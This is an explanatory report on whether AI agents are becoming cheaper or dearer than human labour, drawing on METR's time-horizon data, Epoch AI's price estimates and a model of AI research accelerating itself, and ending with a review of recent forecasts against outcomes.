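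The two companies do not represent the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI development. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than either company's spending has grown.

Epoch AI found that chips' capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power, measured in simple arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from its Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Agents depend heavily on both because they have to keep a long record of their work available. If models' size and efficiency had stayed the same and no idle capacity had been put to use, agents' total output could have grown at most about 4.6-fold.

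Demand within the AI companies is growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the coding agent use of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling every month. Such growth cannot last long, since it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year.

If demand outgrows capacity, the price of a token can rise even as the cost of producing it falls. Epoch AI considers a shortage of computing power likely if current trends continue, particularly for agents that handle long records. In that case, it expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. The average price per token could then stay flat or fall, even though every customer who still needed the best model would pay more.

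## Whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to human labour

Longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI agent does them, so agents become more expensive relative to human labour only if their costs grow faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

In December 2025, Toby Ord argued that there was moderate evidence that AI agents were becoming more expensive relative to human labour. A critic who analysed METR's records of individual runs replied in 2026 that successful runs cost about 3% as much as human labour, and that this share had not risen. The critic has the better evidence on computing costs. But the 3% excludes failed attempts and the cost of having people check the results, which can be several times the computing cost.

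### Ord's hourly cost

Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are the time a human would need, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord estimated costs from a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, rather than from METR's total spending on each model. METR keeps its agents running until more computing stops helping, and often well beyond that point, so the total may be many times what the result required. The chart shows the time horizon each agent reaches as its budget per task increases, with both axes logarithmic.

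On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of one, because doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged. Lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. The human curve nearly follows one of these lines, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. The following figures for one agent are invented.

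| Budget per task | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15 minutes | $4 |
| $2 | 1 hour | $2 |
| $8 | 2 hours | $4 |
| $80 | 2.5 hours | $32 |

Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot, which in the example is the $2 budget. A 1% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 1% below the sweet spot and by less than 1% above it. The saturation point comes at a higher budget, where a 10% increase lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The example agent is at about this point between $8 and $80, where a tenfold increase in budget lengthens the horizon by 25%. Ord acknowledges that the 10-to-1 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly marks where each curve levels off.

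On METR's chart, a human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. The agents' lowest hourly rates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, but their rates were much higher near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so its budget had to grow from about $10 to $240 to make its horizon 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 would fail half the time and cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that the engineer would do for $180.

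Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in spending. If so, practical uses would fall further behind the trend over time. He compared such agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

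Ord acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line. Some agents also did not submit answers until their budget had almost run out, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress.

A more serious problem was that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an especially expensive model. Ord found the results puzzlingly high and suspected the true costs were several times lower. Dividing o3's rate by three would bring it to $117 an hour, just below the engineer's. The upward trend also depended heavily on these two models. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, still showed higher costs for models with longer horizons, but OpenAI's reasoning models stood out less.

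### The cost of successful runs

The critic divided the cost of each successful run by the cost of a person doing the same task. METR's public data include the human cost of each task and the number of tokens in each run, which the critic multiplied by list prices to get the cost of the run. For each model, the critic used only successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. The median ratio for recent frontier models was about 3%. It showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and using a narrower or wider band of task lengths did not change this.

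If an agent's cost stays at a constant fraction of the human cost, its cost per task still rises as the tasks get longer. At $120 an hour, 3% of the human cost is $3.60 for a one-hour task and $57.60 for a 16-hour task. An agent whose horizon grew from one hour to 16 would cost 16 times as much per task at its horizon, yet remain equally competitive with a person. Rising frontier cost therefore does not prove that AI labour is becoming too expensive to compete with human labour.

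Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, had described how this could happen. He expects an agent's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to a certain length, after which more spending brings poorer returns. With a better agent, cost stays proportional up to a longer task length. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. His charts used invented data, so the critic's cost ratios added a measurement.

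Greenblatt also expected exceptions. In his essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he suggested that where answers are easy to check, an agent might need eight times as much computing to complete tasks twice as long. Its cost relative to a person's would then quadruple each time task length doubled, the pattern that worried Ord.

The critic also asked how quickly time horizons would have grown if employers had refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human price. An agent's affordable 50% time horizon is the longest task it has at least an even chance of completing within a given spending cap. That chance is the probability that the agent succeeds multiplied by the probability that a success costs less than the cap. Suppose an agent solves 50% of two-hour tasks, and half of those successes cost less than 1/32 of the human price. It completes only 25% of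 the tasks within that cap, so its affordable horizon is shorter than two hours.

For models released after 2024, capping spending made little difference to the speed of progress. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or limited to 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human price. Some models dropped out under the strictest cap, but enough remained to continue the trend. The results were similar when the required chance of success was 80%. Even without a cap, the horizon doubled faster than the 131 days METR found, probably because these results cover a shorter and more recent period.

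### Why the two methods disagree

The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of all lengths, so success on an eight-hour task lengthens the horizon even if the agent could already do every two-hour task. Reaching a horizon of 1.6 hours may therefore require some successes on tasks of four hours or more, and a budget large enough to pay for them. Ord's method divides that budget by 1.6 hours.

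In the critic's data, GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. The budget works out to $6.25 an hour ($10 over 1.6 hours), compared with $0.86 an hour for the successful runs ($1.29 over 1.5 hours). Dividing the budget by the horizon uses a spending limit to estimate a typical cost. Most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon above the $10 budget came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

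The critic found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could easily create a trend or hide one, whereas an error that was the same for every model would not affect the trend.

Another large part of the disagreement comes from the prices used. The budget method gives between $5 and $59 an hour at the models' 50% horizons when it uses the models' own list prices instead of estimates based on o1. All of these rates are below the engineer's $120. Even if one accepts Ord's method, the corrected prices do not support the suggestion that some agents already cost as much as people.

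Still, the budget matters if failed runs use all of it. If an agent has a $10 limit, fails half the time and uses the full $10 on every failure, each success comes with one failure on average. Together they cost $11.29 ($1.29 for the success and $10 for the failure), which is close to the figure Ord's method uses. For a 1.6-hour task, that is about 6% of the human price. When the critic included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot in total, but changed little for most other models.

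### How far to trust the 3%

Successful runs may be cheap because the agent succeeds mainly at the cheap tasks. For example, an agent might attempt ten tasks that each take a person two hours, where five need $5 of computing each and five need $100 each. If it completes only the $5 tasks, the median cost of a success is $5, which doesn't reflect the cost of automating the other five.

This problem affects the level of the ratio more than its trend. Every model fails at about half the tasks at its 50% horizon, so counting only successes excludes a similar share of runs for each model. The critic also found ratios well below one at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there. The trend would be misleading only if the tasks that newer models succeed at were increasingly unrepresentative of the full set.

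The costs are estimates. METR's data give total tokens without separating input from output, so the critic used the average of the two prices. For a model that costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the average is $30 per million. If 90% of an agent's tokens were input, the true cost would be $14 per million, or less with a discount for cached text. The price source could also be wrong by a factor of two, as it was when it listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price. The critic compared the method with a few runs whose exact costs METR had recorded and found it reasonably accurate.

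METR also ran different models with different harnesses, the software around each model. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can cost substantially different amounts under different harnesses even when its success rates are close. Cost differences between model generations may therefore partly reflect differences in their harnesses.

The cost of human labour is uncertain too, because METR mostly timed people who were new to the work. If an employee who knew the code took a third as long, the cost ratio would rise from 3% to 9%. That is still low, and such an error would change the trend only if its size varied with task length.

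### What a finished task costs when half the attempts fail

Take a task that a person does in two hours at $120 an hour, for $240. An agent's attempt costs 3% of that, or $7.20, and succeeds half the time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the cost-of-pass formula applies, with the cost of checking added:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / probability of success

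With free automatic checks, this comes to $14.40. The table shows how quickly human labour changes the result.

| Arrangement | Cost per finished task | Share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $240.00 | 100% |
| The agent retries, with free automatic checks | $14.40 | 6% |
| The agent retries, and a person checks each attempt for 15 minutes | $74.40 | 31% |
| The agent retries, and a person checks each attempt for an hour | $254.40 | 106% |
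| The agent tries once, a person checks for 15 minutes and does the task if the agent failed | $157.20 | 66% |

The last row is the most realistic for tasks without automatic checks, because retrying often does not help. GPT-5, for example, always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third. If an agent with this pattern succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, then after one failure there is a two in three chance that it can never do the task, and a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. The second attempt costs $37.20 including checking and saves an average of $40 of human labour, so it is barely worthwhile.

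Even if computing and checking were free, people would still have to do the one-third of tasks that the agent never completes. An employer who needs every task done would pay at least a third of the human price, unless someone could tell in advance which tasks to leave out of the comparison. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure agents, describes a related measure that assigns each task to the model or the person, whichever is cheaper.

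For work like that in the last row of the table, greater reliability would reduce the cost of AI much more than cheaper computing would. A tenfold fall in computing costs would lower the total only from 66% to 63% of the human price, while raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would lower it to 36%.

Studies of deployed agents also suggest that labour is a major cost. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), labour was the largest cost and electricity the smallest. People had to write and calibrate an independent checking program for each new type of task before they could compare any results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) warns that a cheaper run can raise the total cost of a job if it leads to more correction.

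The cheapest agent per success may also be the wrong choice for an employer who needs the same result every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Including failed attempts, GPT-5.4 cost $0.131 per success and Claude Opus 5 cost $0.475, about 3.6 times as much. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed all 20 times gives $6.80 for GPT-5.4 and $13.30 for Opus 5, about twice as much. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place to second on this measure.

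### The models Ord compared

In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain objected that every model in the analysis was among the best available when it came out. Comparing such models shows what a new capability costs at first, but not what it costs a year later. Denain estimated that the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, if the first agent able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model did it for $50,000, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

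At this rate, the cost of an agent with o3's ability would fall from $350 an hour, Ord's highest figure, to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. The launch price would matter little to an employer who could wait that long.

Choosing a cheaper current model can save as much as waiting for prices to fall. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared agents on long AI research and development tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at a mean cost of $89.90 per run, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per run. Each score is the best of three runs, so reaching it costs about $270 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $50 for GPT-5.5. A cost trend based only on the top scorer would leave out a model that scored 0.018 lower at less than a fifth of the cost.

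Ord's claim about newly available capabilities can still hold under Denain's argument, but high costs would then delay their practical use rather than prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that the hourly cost of the newest agents doubles each year relative to human labour, while the price of any given capability falls tenfold a year. Each year's new capabilities would then take 3.6 months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Practical use would fall further behind the frontier, as Ord predicted, but would still advance exponentially. If the frontier horizon doubled every four months, the affordable horizon would double every 5.2 months.

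The delay could be longer outside benchmarks, where small models that imitate large ones tend to do less well. Denain also warned that a model below a certain size may be unable to work as a capable general agent.

### If failures strike at a constant rate

A separate argument holds that AI will remain uncompetitive on long tasks even if computing becomes very cheap. It starts from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. For a task of length t and a horizon h,

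probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The cost of an attempt grows in proportion to the length of the task, as does the cost of a person. But the number of attempts needed for one success grows exponentially, so

cost per success / human cost = r × 2^(t/h)

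where r is the cost of one attempt as a share of the human cost. If r is 3%, the agent breaks even with a person on tasks about five times as long as its horizon. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, that is 20 hours. Making computing ten times cheaper extends the limit to about 34 hours, while doubling the horizon extends it to about 40. A twofold gain in horizon would be worth more than a tenfold fall in price.

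At 16 times the horizon, the agent would need 65,536 attempts per success. However, this figure depends on the failure rate staying constant on tasks far longer than those at which agents usually succeed, and the evidence for that is weak. If the rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be only a quarter to a sixth.

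Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model of failure over time, which replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^k. A k below one means success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. METR's ratio of a quarter to a sixth implies a k of about 0.63 to 0.82, which is within Hamilton's range for the best models. Ord accepted the result and concluded that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.

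The table shows the computing cost per success, as a share of the human cost, if an agent attempts each of many tasks once and each attempt costs 3% of the human cost. The last column uses the curve METR fits to its data, with a slope of 0.6.

| Task length divided by the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
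| 2 | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 48% | 15% | 10% |
| 8 | 768% | 34% | 13% |
| 16 | about 197,000% | 116% | 19% |

The three curves are hard to tell apart near the horizon, where most of the useful data lie, but at 16 times the horizon the highest cost is about 10,000 times the lowest. The exponential barrier comes from extending one of these curves, and the other two also fit the data reasonably well.

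A better fit still does not show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a constant failure rate within every task can produce a curve like METR's, as long as the rate differs between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. The agent then completes 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 13% (36% squared) at 16 hours. The result is higher because the easier tasks make up nearly all of the agent's successes at long lengths, not because the agent improves as it works.

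A mixture of easier and harder tasks is better for a buyer than a uniform failure rate if the buyer can tell in advance which tasks are easier. Otherwise, the buyer pays for many attempts that will almost certainly fail, and repeating them is as wasteful as the exponential argument implies.

Long tasks may also be harder from the start. Zhao gave the open model gpt-oss-20b 48-step and 96-step versions of the same problems. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version. About half the drop came from the longer lists of information in the prompt. The exercise was synthetic, so the result may not carry over to software work, but it undermines the assumption that a two-day task is just two one-day tasks in a row.

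The exponential argument is weakest when somebody can check the work along the way. If the failure rate is constant, a task eight times as long as the horizon costs 768% of the human price when attempted in one go. Splitting it into eight horizon-length pieces reduces the cost to 6%, because a failure wastes only the work on one piece. Checking and handing over the pieces costs extra, and some work is hard to divide. METR deliberately chose tasks that are not trivial to split into independent parts.

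### METR's newer cost data

METR (July 2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

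METR estimated that people needed around 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models work on the problem with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300. In this small sample, the newest agents stayed competitive with people at larger budgets than the older ones did.

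The agents stopped being cheaper than human labour well before they had spent their full budgets. Opus 4.8 finished with an improvement of about 1.5%, which would cost $3,750 in human labour at METR's rate, so a full $10,000 run would cost about 2.7 times as much as a person. A second run would not necessarily double the gain, because the agent may already have found most of the improvements it can find. An agent can therefore be cheaper than a person for the first part of a project and more expensive for the rest.

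These figures are rough. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks that its harness used them inefficiently. The speedrun's maintainer considered only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's good enough to adopt. The human price matters even more:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
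| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR probably underestimated the human effort, since its figure omits upstream research and most of the time that contributors spent thinking and discussing ideas. One of the two contributors it interviewed estimated that background work at about 500 hours over the year. Including it would raise the human cost and make the agents cheaper by comparison.

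Evidence from NanoGPT does not settle the dispute about METR's software tasks, which agents either pass or fail. The most useful evidence for those tasks would be the exact cost of every run, including failures, for successive models with the same harness. Analysts could then plot the cost per success at each model's horizon against the model's release date. Ord listed this as a missing step, and the critic could do it only with estimated prices. Analysts would also need longer tasks, because METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing set.

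To compare the cost of agents and employees, researchers would also have to record the time people spend checking and repairing the agents' work. If computing stays near 3% of the price of human labour, even a large change in token costs will affect the total cost less than whether an hour of agent work takes five or fifty minutes to check.

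## What each trend can forecast

An employer waiting for AI to take over a job can use the trend in frontier performance to forecast when some model will first be able to do the job, at whatever cost. The trend in the fixed-performance price can then be used to forecast how much longer it will take for the job to become cheap enough. The trend in fixed-budget performance can forecast how much AI would still improve if buyers stopped raising their spending.

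A forecast of when an agent will first do a job depends on which period of the trend the forecaster extends. Suppose the best agent has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the job takes a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. The horizon has to double 3.3 times to reach 160 hours, at which point the agent would still fail at half of such jobs. Those doublings take 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, 14 months at METR's rate since 2023, and 21 months at the rate since 2019.

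The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same problem. According to Epoch AI, its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI equates to four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to rise 8 points. It was therefore probably rising faster than its longer trend, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted new capabilities later than they arrived.

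### The delay before a capability becomes affordable

Let P₀ be the price of a job when a model first manages it, and suppose that the price falls D-fold a year. After t years, the job costs P₀/Dᵗ. If the first price is R times what the buyer can afford, the price has to fall R-fold, so Dᵗ must equal R. Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

delay = ln(R) / ln(D)

A job that starts at ten times the affordable price becomes affordable in 0.9 years if its price falls 13-fold a year, the average decline Roodman measured. It takes 1.5 years at 4.7-fold a year, Roodman's rate for levels of performance that are two years old.

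The delay depends on the logarithm of R, so a poor guess at the first price changes it only a little. Doubling that price adds about three months to the delay if prices fall 13-fold a year, and five months if they fall 4.7-fold. The choice of D matters much more. At the rates in the two versions of Zhu's index, a tenfold fall in price would take between three and four and a half years. Those rates describe the average model on sale, so they suit a firm tied to one supplier better than a firm that can always switch to the cheapest.

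In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Denain gives the example of a job whose cost falls from $50,000 to $500 in two years, which assumes a tenfold fall each year. That is the fast end of Denain's range. At the slow end, a fivefold fall each year, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years. Roodman and Bye compare their 13-fold annual decline to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

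| Years after first appearance | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 13-fold a year | Decline that slows with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,846 | $1,330 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $296 | $142 |
| 3 | $400 | $50 | $23 | $30 |
| 4 | $80 | $5 | $1.75 | $6.40 |

The last column uses Roodman's rates, which slow from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold after two years, and assumes no further slowing.

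If the decline slows, the first tenfold fall takes 7 months, the second 9, the third 16, and each later one 18. If the decline stays at the average rate of 13-fold a year, every tenfold fall takes 11 months. A buyer who needs only a tenfold fall therefore waits less than the average rate implies. A 1,000-fold fall takes about 32 months either way. A 10,000-fold fall takes 4.2 years if the decline slows and 3.6 years if it stays constant.

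These rates come from exam questions and puzzles, and a $50,000 job also needs people to check the result. Suppose the checking costs $300 and the buyer can afford $500 in total. Only $200 is left for computing, so R is 250 instead of 100. If computing costs fall 13-fold a year, the delay rises from 1.8 years to 2.2. If the checking costs $600, cheaper computing alone will never make the job affordable to this buyer.

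### From the frontier to a gaming card

Some users want to run a model on their own computer, where no supplier can read their data or withdraw the service. For them, a capability becomes available when an open-weight model that has it fits on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

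That remains the latest estimate for consumer cards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's work on the subject, listed no newer estimate in late November 2026.

According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study, the lag was 6 months on the Intelligence Index and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The lags may differ because developers can tune a small model to an exam more easily than to the varied requests of LMArena's users. Epoch AI warned that such tuning could make the real-world lag somewhat longer than the measured one.

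*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures for open-weight models of any size. It measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

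Models of this class can be far too big for a gaming card. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even at half a byte each, they take up 550 gigabytes, while an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. The models in Epoch AI's consumer study had at most about 33 billion parameters. A model on a home computer has to be both open and small, so its lag cannot be shorter than that of the best open model.

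Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open model lags the frontier by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, so the lag for models that run on a gaming card is probably longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which complicates regulation. The evidence for that is better for exam questions than for long agentic work. But a capability can spread even if the model doesn't fit on a home computer, since anyone can rent larger machines. In another Epoch AI test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

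### If spending stops growing

If buyers cap what they pay per task while developers keep training larger models, the best forecast is that fixed-budget performance continues on its past trend. If developers' budgets also stop growing, progress should slow further, because larger training runs have helped improve performance at every price.

The inputs Tadepalli collected allow a rough estimate of how fast time horizons would grow if budgets stayed flat. Algorithmic progress added 1.27 log points a year to effective compute, and larger training runs added 1.50. Since chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, a flat budget would still buy 0.40 log points more computing a year. Effective compute would then grow at 60% of its former rate, and a horizon that had doubled every 131 days would double about every seven months.

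This is optimistic if algorithmic progress slows along with growth in computing. If it slowed in the same proportion, as it does in the long run in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon would double only about every 16 months.

### When AI research could speed itself up

AI systems might make up for the lost growth in spending by doing the research themselves. In October 2026, Tadepalli modeled an extreme case, called a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

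The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output, on the tasks AI can do, per unit of computing power used to run automated researchers (inference). If AI becomes better at a task it already does, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

Earlier models measured all research in one unit, so enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

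The technology level, A, rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research output and δ is a constant. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling R does not double progress. β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. To keep accelerating, research output has to grow fast enough to overcome β, and this can fail in two ways.

If AI became extremely cheap but never learned to do more than half of the tasks in research, people would become the bottleneck, because research needs all the tasks. In Tadepalli's baseline, even unlimited AI labour would then raise output to only about 6 times what the people could produce alone. With 90% of the tasks automated, the limit would be about 370 times. Efficiency gains therefore cannot sustain the acceleration unless AI also keeps learning to do more of the tasks.

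Suppose AI learns one task after another but does not become more efficient. A laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 1,000. Its total output never exceeds the work of 2,000 researchers, no matter how many tasks the AI can do, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, both of which must be above one. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. When a ratio is above one, a doubling of effort yields more than enough to produce the next doubling.

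The estimate of efficiency returns divides efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives 1.07. Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's data, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The formula is

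capability returns = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here k = 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rare, and σ = 0.61 measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The horizon grows at g_h = 1.93 log points a year, and a share s = 46% of that growth comes from software. Research staff grows at rate g_R. The result is about 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence.

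| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Capability alone was sufficient in 37% of the simulations, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it also depends on the choice of input ranges. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

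The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Faster growth in time horizons would therefore barely change this forecast. If the horizon doubled every four months instead of every 131 days, capability returns would rise from 3.45 to about 3.7, and efficiency returns would stay at 1.07.

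AI prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, profit margins shrink, and developers use extra computing power in training to make models cheaper to run. Those savings would be smaller or absent if computing power were fixed, so the price trend can overstate efficiency gains. Roodman's 13-fold annual price decline, or 2.54 log points, would put efficiency returns at about 3 if all of it were counted as efficiency.

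Tadepalli's preferred measure, the fall in open-weight prices after removing hardware gains, is 1.17 log points a year. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The baseline is lower because it averages this measure with three estimates from training, one of which is only 0.09. The measure of research effort matters just as much. If research effort includes computing power for experiments, it grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Whether the baseline is above or below one depends on choices of measure that cannot be settled from the data.

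Capability returns have more room for error, but the evidence for their inputs is also weak. The value of k is estimated from 15 tasks longer than four hours, and including tasks as short as one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52. Nobody has measured σ directly. Capability returns are still about 1.4 if either k or σ takes its lowest value, but they fall to 0.54 if both do.

The model also leaves out some factors that could change the answer. It has no separate role for experiments, and a shortage of computing power for them could stop an acceleration that the model predicts. The model could also be too pessimistic about an acceleration, because it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient, and it never reaches full automation.

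Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI progress could target efficiency. At the baseline, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out the explosion. At the top of the interval, the cut would have to be 60%, so a policy designed around the baseline could easily fall short.

### How recent forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

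| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

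Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most but still far too low. This was partly because Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and so forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one is 14, so a halfway forecast would be 10. If the faster trend continued for two years, that forecast would be 8 points too low, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 according to Epoch AI.

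Todd also misjudged low scores on benchmarks. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. The two rises are also nearly equal in logits, at 0.71 and 0.81. A forecaster who extends a straight line in percentage points from the bottom of the S-curve will almost always underestimate future progress.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One reason was that Todd expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

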